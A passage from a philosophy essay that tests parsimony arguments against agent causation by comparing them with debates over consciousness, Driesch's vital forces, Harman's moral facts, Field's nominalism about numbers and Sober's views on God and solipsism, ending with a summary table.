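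Daniel Dennett argued for a similar view over several decades. He compared consciousness to the desktop on a computer screen, where the picture of a folder helps people use the machine although nothing inside looks like a folder. He thought we should start from illusionism, just as anyone investigating a magic trick starts by looking for a way to produce the effect without magic.

The difference between the razors of silence and denial matters here. B. F. Skinner argued that psychologists could predict behaviour from its circumstances without mentioning inner states. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, points out that this is a reason to stay silent about inner states and leaves open whether they exist. Illusionists go further and deny that the special qualities exist. To support that denial, they need more than a psychology that does without these qualities, so they promise to explain why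 people believe in them.

In 2018 Chalmers named the task of finding that explanation the meta-problem of consciousness. The task is to explain why people say that they are conscious and that consciousness is puzzling, without assuming that they are right. He expects that there is a physical explanation, since saying something is behaviour. As part of it, he suggests that a brain that keeps track of what it sees does not need information about its own nerve cells, so it might represent red as a simple quality and represent itself as directly aware of that quality. A person with such a brain, if asked how they knew they were seeing red, would say that they just knew, because they would have nothing further to report. They might well find the quality impossible to explain in physical terms.

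Chalmers recognises that this would explain much of what he has written about the hard problem. An illusionist can then argue that our beliefs about consciousness can be fully explained without assuming they are true, so we have no good reason to hold them. Chalmers replies that explaining the beliefs does not explain the experiences. He also argues more briefly that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody would feel pain if illusionism were true, and that illusionism is therefore false. The illusionist will accept the first premise but reject the second if "pain" means a state that alarms people and makes them pull away, and will reject the first if it means a state with a special inner quality.

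A common objection is that the illusion of consciousness would itself be an experience. When a straight stick looks bent in water, there is still something it is like to see it. John Searle held that with consciousness, the appearance is the reality, so if it seems to Alice that she is in pain, she is.

Frankish answers that "seems" need not refer to a feeling. A faulty fuel gauge can represent an empty tank as full without feeling anything, and a brain could likewise represent itself as having an inner quality that it does not have. This makes illusionism consistent, so its opponents cannot refute it just by appealing to the usual meaning of "illusion". But it also means that ordinary illusions support the view much less than they seemed to. When a straight stick looks bent in water, we deny that it is bent but still accept that it has a felt appearance of being bent. Illusionists ask us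 to explain away the felt appearance too, and so far they have only sketches of how a brain could produce such a strong conviction that it exists.

### Panpsychists and idealists

Panpsychists, like physicalists, claim that parsimony is on their side. They hold that consciousness, in some very simple form, is a basic feature of all matter. Philip Goff argues that physics describes what matter does, such as attract and repel other matter, but not what it is in itself. The only matter we know from the inside is in our brains, and there we find experience. Goff thinks the simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter is of the same kind, because giving it some other inner nature would mean positing a second kind of thing about which we know nothing.

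However, the sample is very small and unusual. Brains differ from rocks in many ways, and much of what happens even in a brain seems to involve no experience. Panpsychists also have to explain how the simple experiences of many particles make up Alice's pain. If this requires extra laws relating simple experiences to billions of particles arranged as a brain, then panpsychists still need the kind of laws Smart found so odd.

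Idealists such as Bernardo Kastrup go further. Kastrup argues that experience is the one thing everybody knows to exist, and that matter outside all experience is a hypothesis. He thinks a single mind can explain everything matter explains, and that individual people are parts of that mind that have become separated from the rest. So he could say about matter what Laplace is supposed to have told Napoleon about God, that he had no need of that hypothesis.

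If parsimony is only a matter of positing few kinds of thing, it gives us no reason to prefer physicalism to idealism, since both posit one kind. A physicalist could reply that a shared world of matter explains why Alice and her friend both see the cup, but Kastrup can appeal to a shared mind. Hans Reichenbach gave a related argument for the external world, claiming that our experiences fit together because something outside us is their common cause. According to Velasco's review, Sober rejects this argument because the common cause might be inside our own minds.

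Velasco says he had expected solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, to count as the parsimonious theory. A theory with an external world posits more but unifies more of what we observe, and it is hard to say whether parsimony or unification matters more. Kastrup's theory faces the same difficulty. It posits only one kind of thing, a universal mind, but that mind has to contain something corresponding to every regularity physicists have found, and Kastrup also has to explain how it divides into people.

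### Why people treat the two cases differently

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only 4.5 per cent of philosophers favoured eliminativism about consciousness, the view that consciousness does not exist. That is less than half the share who denied free will. About half were physicalists about the mind, so most physicalists evidently think their view is compatible with the existence of consciousness.

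Physicalists can treat pain as they treat choice. Smart accepts that Alice is in pain and thinks her pain is a process in her brain, just as a compatibilist accepts that she chose coffee and thinks her choosing was the activity of her brain. Both use the razor only against the further claim that the pain or the choosing is something more. A physicalist therefore rejects both non-physical pain and irreducible agent causation. Pain looks like an exception only because "consciousness" is a name for what everybody accepts, while "agent causation" is a name for the further claim.

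Someone who agrees with Chalmers about consciousness but rejects agent causation needs a different explanation. They can say that Alice's pain is a fact any theory has to allow for, while agent causation is one theory of how her choices come about. Alice could become convinced that her choosing coffee consisted in her desires and beliefs causing her decision, and still believe that she had chosen and that choosing had felt as it did. This assumes Clarke is right that the feeling doesn't include the idea that nothing more basic was at work. But if she became convinced that her pain was nothing but nerve cells firing, she might well feel that the theory had left out what she was asking about.

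The difference is real, but it does not protect a dualist from every part of the argument against agent causation. A dualist who accepts closure cannot object that agent causation makes no difference to what people do or say, because he believes the same of pain. He has to rely on our being directly acquainted with our experiences. An agent-causalist might then claim to be directly acquainted with her own agency, as O'Connor nearly does. The dualist's best answer is that people who look for agent causation in their experience disagree about whether it is there, even when they have no doubt that they feel pain. Illusionists deny that we are acquainted with special inner qualities either, so he can claim only that far more people are sure of those qualities than of agent causation.

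Accepting one addition to physics does not make the next one easier to justify, either. A dualist who posits laws to account for pain has also explained why choosing feels like something. The dualist has no reason to add a power to settle choices unless physical causes and the new laws leave something unexplained.

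## The same argument applied to vital forces, moral facts and numbers

The best case for adding a cause to physics starts with an observation that physics seems unable to explain. The German embryologist Hans Driesch thought he had made such an observation in 1891, when he separated the cells of sea-urchin embryos and watched them develop. He eventually concluded that a non-physical agent was directing their growth. Physicalists often group such vital forces with phlogiston as ideas that science outgrew, but biologists took decades to answer Driesch's argument properly.

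### Driesch's half-embryos

Driesch was following up an experiment by Wilhelm Roux, who in 1888 had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle. The other cell grew into half an embryo. Roux inferred that an egg contains separate instructions for each part of the body and distributes them among different cells as it divides. On this view, each of the first two cells could build only its own half of the animal, left or right.

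Driesch shook two-cell sea-urchin embryos in a tube of seawater until the cells came apart, and expected to find half-larvae. Many cells died, but survivors grew into complete larvae, only smaller than usual. Cells from four-cell embryos could do the same. He also pressed embryos between glass plates, which forced their cells into unusual positions, and they still formed normal larvae after he released them. (Roux had left the dead cell attached to the living one. Later experimenters who removed it got whole frog embryos too.)

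Each early cell could evidently become any part of the larva, and which part it became depended on its position. Driesch at first hoped for a physical explanation, but by 1899 he had decided there could not be one. He argued that if a machine inside the embryo built the larva, it would have different parts in different places, and cutting it in two would leave neither half complete. Since each half of an embryo builds a complete larva, he concluded that the builder was not a machine.

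He called the builder an entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. It had no location and supplied no energy. It held back some of the chemical reactions possible in a cell and let others go ahead, rather like an agent who settles only what physics leaves open.

Suppose a physicalist had used the four-premise argument against Driesch in 1900. An entelechy would have been a cause over and above physical causes, so premise 2 was true. But Driesch denied the counterpart of premise 3, that physical causes account for the growth of embryos, and nobody could describe the physical causes he had overlooked. Under Occam's razor, we leave out what we do not need, and Driesch had an argument that we needed the entelechy.

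### What replaced the entelechy

Embryologists answered him by finding out how the embryo works. A sea-urchin egg contains different substances at the top and the bottom. Its first two divisions run from top to bottom, like cuts that quarter an apple through the core, so each of the first four cells gets some of each substance. The third division runs across the middle.

In the 1920s and 1930s the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius separated an embryo's upper cells from its lower ones. The upper half became a hollow ball with no gut, and the lower half became a defective larva with an oversized gut. When he added four small cells from the very bottom of an embryo to an upper half, it grew into a nearly normal larva.

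A vitalist could say that an entelechy can work with the left half of an embryo but not with the upper half, and could just as easily have said the opposite if the results had been reversed. The hypothesis that the top and bottom contain different substances leads us to expect that cutting across the middle will do more harm than cutting from top to bottom. Hörstadius's results favour this hypothesis because they matched that prediction when they could have contradicted it.

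This still left the question of how half an embryo could make a larva with the right proportions. Lewis Wolpert, who had worked on sea urchins, showed in the late 1960s that a simple chemical arrangement could do it. Suppose that a row of cells has length L, and that the concentration c of some chemical falls steadily from 1 at one end to 0 at the other:

c(x) = 1 − x/L

where x is the distance from the first end. If cells become one type where c is above 2/3, another where it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and a third where it is below 1/3, the boundaries fall at L/3 and 2L/3. A row of 30 cells forms three groups of ten. If someone cuts the row in half and the concentrations at the new ends return to 1 and 0, the remaining 15 cells form three groups of five. The pattern is complete and half the size, although each cell responds only to the chemical around it.

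Real embryos are more complicated, but biologists now know many of the molecules involved. A protein called beta-catenin enters the nuclei of cells at the bottom of the sea-urchin embryo and helps switch on the genes for making a gut. If experimenters keep it out of the nuclei, the embryo develops much like Hörstadius's upper halves. In 2002 Eric Davidson and his colleagues published a map of more than 40 genes that regulate one another as the gut and skeleton begin to form.

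The discovery of what DNA does also exposed the mistake in Driesch's argument about machines. He assumed that dividing the embryo would divide the machine. But a cell copies all its DNA before it divides, so both new cells have the full set of instructions.

Biochemists found physical causes for things that people had credited to life itself. Louis Pasteur had held that fermentation needed living cells, but in 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with juice from crushed yeast. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod described how a bacterium makes a molecule that blocks certain genes until milk sugar is available, and in 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill showed that this molecule is a protein. Such a protein holds back a possible reaction and then lets it go ahead, which Driesch thought only an entelechy could do.

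These detailed explanations defeated vitalism. The razor was needed only against a vitalist who said that entelechies were still at work, doing exactly what the genes and proteins would have done without them. Sober discusses a similar claim in an interview with Richard Marshall, that God has guided some mutations in ways that no scientist could detect. He uses the razor of silence when he scoffs at this claim, because his stated reason is that there is no evidence it has happened, not that biologists have evidence it never has.

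A general ban on extra causes would have been a poor substitute for the embryological evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "mechanical philosophers" of the early seventeenth century thought that material particles act only by colliding. That rules out a mind that moves the body, as Leibniz saw, or an entelechy, but it also rules out gravity as Newton described it.

Sober thinks vitalism relates to physicalism about life the way dualism relates to physicalism about the mind. He thinks thought experiments cannot settle whether vitalism or dualism is true. Chalmers disagrees about the mind. He says vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, and that nothing remained to explain once biologists had found the mechanisms. But he thinks a complete account of what brains do would still leave experience unexplained.

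On this question, agent causation seems closer to vital forces than to experience, because the agent-causalist proposes a cause of something that happens. But neither side in the debate about agent causation yet has evidence like that in the debate about embryos, where the half-size larvae seemed to support vital forces and Davidson's map helped explain development without them.

### Harman's burning cat

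People's belief in right and wrong does not come from experiments like Driesch's. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman asks whether moral facts explain any observations. He imagines someone who comes round a corner and sees young people pour petrol on a cat and set it on fire. She seems to see straight away that this is wrong, without having to work it out.

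Harman compares an observer who sees a cat being burned and thinks it is wrong with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which made the trail. The first observer's thought is best explained by the burning cat and the moral outlook she acquired growing up, and Harman thinks this explanation does not need to include the fact that burning the cat is wrong.

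Let J be her judgement that the act is wrong, U her upbringing and psychology, N all the non-moral facts about the scene, and W the claim that the act really is wrong. Harman's point is that

Pr(J | U, N and W) = Pr(J | U, N and not W)

In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter distinguishes this challenge from the reliability challenge, which is for moral realists to explain how we could be right about morality as often as they suppose. On Millum's account, Harman's argument counts only against moral facts that do not reduce to natural ones. This restriction corresponds to premise 2. If being wrong just is being a certain kind of harmful act, there is no additional moral fact for the razor to remove.

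### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered that we often explain things by citing moral facts. Pomona College's course notes *Reply to Harman* (2021) give three of his examples. Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain why he instigated the Holocaust. Midshipman Woodworth was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped in the mountains of California, but failed because he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also thinks strong opposition to slavery arose when and where it did partly because slavery was worse in North America than it had been in Latin America.

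Sturgeon also denies that the observer would have made the same judgement if burning the cat had not been wrong. It was wrong because it was gratuitously cruel. For their action not to have been wrong, the young people would have had to be doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and then she would not have condemned them.

Harman's equation avoids this reply by keeping all the non-moral facts the same and removing only the wrongness. Sturgeon objects that we cannot separate the wrongness from those facts, because the beliefs and desires that led Hitler to act as he did are also what made him depraved. The dispute therefore resembles the one about whether pain, or the temperature of a gas, can be a cause even though it depends on something more basic.

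But wrongness is less securely tied to cruelty than temperature is to molecules. Two people can agree that an act was gratuitously cruel and still disagree about whether anything is really wrong. Both will expect observers to react in the same way, so no reaction can show which of them is right. Sturgeon relies on a moral theory to connect cruelty with wrongness. He replies that scientists rely on theories too, and that a false scientific theory can also lead to false observations. This is true, but a physicist who believes in protons expects to see different things from one who does not.

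The slavery example seems his strongest, because evidence could support or undermine a historical claim. A historian might replace the word "worse" with a list of facts about how owners treated enslaved people. But "worse" might still pick out what those facts have in common, much as List's taxi drivers share something that a physicist would find hard to state. A short list of causes is not much of an advantage in history. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, quotes Wesley Salmon's remark that a very simple hypothesis in anthropology or sociology may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification.

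However, defenders of moral facts need to show that these explanations are better than their rivals, and Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, complains that nobody has done so. Sterelny and Fraser, in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, offer a partial defence by identifying many moral facts with facts about what helps people to cooperate. Such facts could explain behaviour, but physicalists already accept them, so explanations of this kind do not support the irreducible moral facts that Harman was attacking.

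In *Two Cornell realisms* (2015), Sober restates Sturgeon's argument in terms of likelihood and concludes that it does not work. One difficulty is that "there are moral facts" does not specify which moral facts there are. Even "slavery is wrong" does not settle how likely people were to oppose slavery in any particular century, since they had kept slaves for thousands of years. To get a prediction, we have to add claims about when people notice that something is wrong, and the prediction may then come entirely from those claims.

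### Sober on debunking moral beliefs

Sober does not conclude that there are no moral facts. He told Marshall that the arguments from parsimony against moral realism do not look good by scientific standards. His chapter *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* gives reasons to doubt the closely related argument that, because evolution and upbringing explain our moral beliefs, no moral statement is true.

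He imagines deciding how many people are in his classroom by drawing one of a hundred numbered slips from an urn. He draws 78 and so believes that 78 people are present. If the slips run from 1 to 100, he had only a 1 per cent chance of drawing the right number. His colleague Rebos counts the people in her own class and gets 104. She is probably right, because the number of people in the room affected her belief. So the origin of a belief can be evidence about whether it is true, and philosophers who dismiss all such reasoning as a fallacy go too far.

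To use this against morality, we would have to show that our moral beliefs are as independent of the moral facts as the slip was of the number of people in the room. That requires an account of what would make a moral belief true, which Sober points out the argument lacks. If cruelty makes an act wrong, the observer's belief depends on what makes it true, because she saw the cruelty. But if wrongness is a separate property with no effects, her belief is independent of it.

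Sober thinks that even in the second case, the argument would show at most that our current moral beliefs are probably untrue. It would not show that no moral statement is true, just as drawing a slip from an urn does not show that the classroom is empty.

This is a good reason to reject the step from debunking to denial, but not to reject the razor of silence. Someone who learns that his beliefs are independent of the facts loses his reason for holding them. Likewise, if physical causes produce our feeling that we settle our choices, we lose our reason for believing in agent causation.

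### Facts that nobody posits to explain anything

Some moral realists accept Harman's claim that moral facts aren't needed to explain what we observe, but deny that we should believe only in what such explanations need. David Enoch argues that we need normative facts to deliberate. When the person who saw the cat burn asks herself whether to call the police, she is trying to find out what she should do, which makes sense only if some answers are better than others. Enoch thinks that if being indispensable for explaining the world is a good reason to believe in something, so is being indispensable for deciding what to do.

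A sceptic will answer that needing something to be true is not evidence that it is. A lost walker needs her map to be accurate, but it may still be wrong. Enoch replies that the same doubt arises about explanation, since we could ask why the world should contain what we need in order to make sense of it. This is awkward for the physicalist, because premise 1 is a rule about what we should believe, and the four-premise argument can be applied to that rule too. Scientists' education explains why they prefer simple theories, so nobody needs a further fact that they *ought* to prefer them. But if the razor removed every fact about what we ought to do or believe, we would have no reason to follow it.

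A physicalist can avoid this by treating the razor as advice for people who want to avoid error. Staying silent about an unneeded hypothesis lowers the risk of error, which is a fact about probability rather than about what anyone ought to do. But the physicalist then has less to say to someone who does not care about avoiding error, and a moral realist may ask why we should not treat morality as leniently.

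Agent-causalists cannot use Enoch's reply so easily, because agent causation is supposed to bring about decisions, whereas a moral fact need not cause anything. Even if they say that they need agent causation to make sense of deliberation or responsibility, and not to explain how bodies move, it is reasonable to ask what difference it makes, as with any supposed cause.

Lange thinks Sober and Huemer overlook another use of simplicity, because their examples all concern what exists. Philosophers also try to state the rules behind practices such as calling something knowledge. After Edmund Gettier described cases of justified true belief that do not seem to be knowledge, most philosophers looked for one further condition to cover them all rather than a separate condition for each. Lange argues that simplicity can legitimately count in favour of such an account. If he is right, it might also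 count in favour of a simple account of when people deserve blame. That account might leave out agent causation, but only if it fitted our considered judgements about blame at least as well as its rivals.

### Can science do without numbers?

Numbers pose a different problem, because physicists mention them all the time. Platonists about mathematics think that numbers exist outside space and time and cause nothing. No planet moves because the number two pushes it, so premise 3 is safe. But Newton's law of gravitation,

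F = Gm₁m₂/r²

says that the force between two bodies has a numerical value that depends on the values of their masses and the distance between them. If there are no numbers, it is hard to see how this could be true.

W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in numbers because our best scientific theories cannot do without them, and we should believe in whatever those theories cannot do without. If their argument works, premise 4 is false of numbers. List argues for free will in much the same way.

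Hartry Field tried to show in *Science Without Numbers* (1980) that physics can do without numbers. In simple cases, it is easy to avoid referring to them. Instead of saying that the number of cups on the table is two, we can say that there is a cup on the table, and another cup, and that every cup on the table is one or the other.

Field did something similar for Newton's theory of gravity. He replaced numerical distances with comparisons between points of space-time, such as whether one point lies between two others or whether two points are as far apart as another two. He compared strengths of the gravitational field in the same way. If the points obey suitable axioms, we can assign numbers to them that match all these comparisons, but the numbers are only convenient labels.

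He also had to explain why mathematics is so useful if it is not true. His answer was that it is conservative. Let N be a theory that mentions only physical things, M a mathematical theory, and A a claim about physical things. Then

if N and M together imply A, N implies A by itself.

Mathematics is a faster way to reach conclusions that would follow without it. Someone who knows that there are seven cups and five glasses to wash can add the numbers to find that there are twelve things to wash, but could reach the same conclusion very slowly using only logic.

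Critics object that Field's theory needs as many points of space-time as there are real numbers, and that some of his results depend on a stronger logic than many philosophers accept. David Malament doubted that the method would work for quantum mechanics, whose equations describe abstract spaces of possible states and not just points and fields. Balaguer has sketched a way to make it work, but nobody has restated all of modern physics without numbers. Field has therefore given a detailed rival account of one important theory and a reason to hope for others.

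It is also unclear how much simpler the result is, because Field removes one kind of thing, numbers, but his laws are much harder to state and use. He can answer that we already have reason to believe in space-time, so its points are not an addition. Someone who thinks space is only a system of relations between bodies will disagree.

### Sober's verdict on numbers

Sober rejects Quine and Putnam's argument for a different reason. In the interview with Marshall, he accepts that if a theory has a probability above 0.95 and implies that numbers exist, then the existence of numbers also has a probability above 0.95. But he denies that evidence for the theory must be evidence for numbers. Suppose a careless dealer lets you see that your next card is red. This doubles the probability that it is the Jack of Hearts:

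Pr(Jack of Hearts) = 1/52, Pr(Jack of Hearts | red) = 1/26

If it is the Jack of Hearts, it must be a Jack. Yet seeing that it is red tells you nothing about whether it is a Jack:

Pr(Jack) = 4/52 = 1/13, Pr(Jack | red) = 2/26 = 1/13

In the same way, the shift in Mercury's orbit may be evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's without being evidence that numbers exist, because both theories use numbers.

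This does not help those who deny that numbers exist, because their argument from parsimony fails by the same standard. If physical bodies would move in the same way with or without numbers, the observations are equally probable whether or not numbers exist. Sober therefore does not count the argument among the successful philosophical arguments from parsimony. He argues that neither side can treat the success of physics as evidence for its view about numbers, though he does not claim that observations can never bear on metaphysical claims.

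### God and the external world

Only two of the arguments Sober examines in *Ockham's Razors* pass his test, the one for identifying mental states with brain states and the one for atheism. According to Steel's review of the book, Sober bases the argument for atheism on the problem of evil, not on the reasoning that people attribute to Laplace. Atheism is the more parsimonious hypothesis, and Sober argues that it also makes the evils we observe more probable than they would be if there were an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. This argument depends on assumptions about what such a God would allow, and it does not count against a God who is less than perfectly good. Sober also does not think that evolutionary biology rules out a God who created the universe and then left it alone.

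Sober rejects the argument against solipsism because the common cause that makes our experiences fit together might lie within our own minds. His encyclopedia entry on the razor offers a comparison. At about 18 months, children begin to sort objects into categories and to ask what everything is called. This suggests a common cause, which Sober explains how psychologists can investigate. If the cause were a general increase in intelligence or memory, other abilities should improve at the same time, but changes in different areas do not occur together in this way. Someone who wants to refute solipsism cannot run a similar test, because any test would only give her more experiences, which the solipsist already attributes to her own mind. So people who believe in cups and deny agent causation cannot use this argument to justify their belief in cups.

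### The posits compared

The table lists these cases alongside the earlier ones. Where the argument worked well, someone had usually developed a detailed rival explanation, and no other evidence supported the posit.

| Posit | What people posited it to explain | Is there a detailed rival explanation? | Is there evidence apart from its explanatory use? | How the argument fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
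| Divine repair of the planets' orbits | How the solar system lasts despite growing irregularities | Yes, for Jupiter and Saturn | None from astronomy | Succeeded once Laplace had done the calculation |
| Vital forces | How part of an embryo can form a whole animal | Yes, from embryology and biochemistry | None | Succeeded, but only after decades of experiments |
| Non-physical consciousness | Nothing, according to dualists, who treat experience as what needs explaining | Only sketches of why people believe in it | Direct acquaintance, which illusionists deny | Stops at premise 4 if physical facts leave experience unexplained |
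| Irreducible moral facts | Moral judgements and some historical events, according to Sturgeon; nothing, according to Enoch | In outline, from psychology and upbringing | The need to decide what to do, if that counts as evidence | Gives some support to silence, but not to denial |
| Numbers | The truth and usefulness of mathematics in science | For Newtonian gravity, but not for all of physics | The apparent obviousness of arithmetic, which Field does not accept as evidence that numbers exist | Undecided at premise 4 |
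| Irreducible agent causation | How a person settles an undetermined choice and can be responsible for it | General evidence from physics, but no detailed account of a choice | The experience of choosing, which is no evidence if premise 3 is true | Supports silence if premises 3 and 4 hold; denial needs a further argument |
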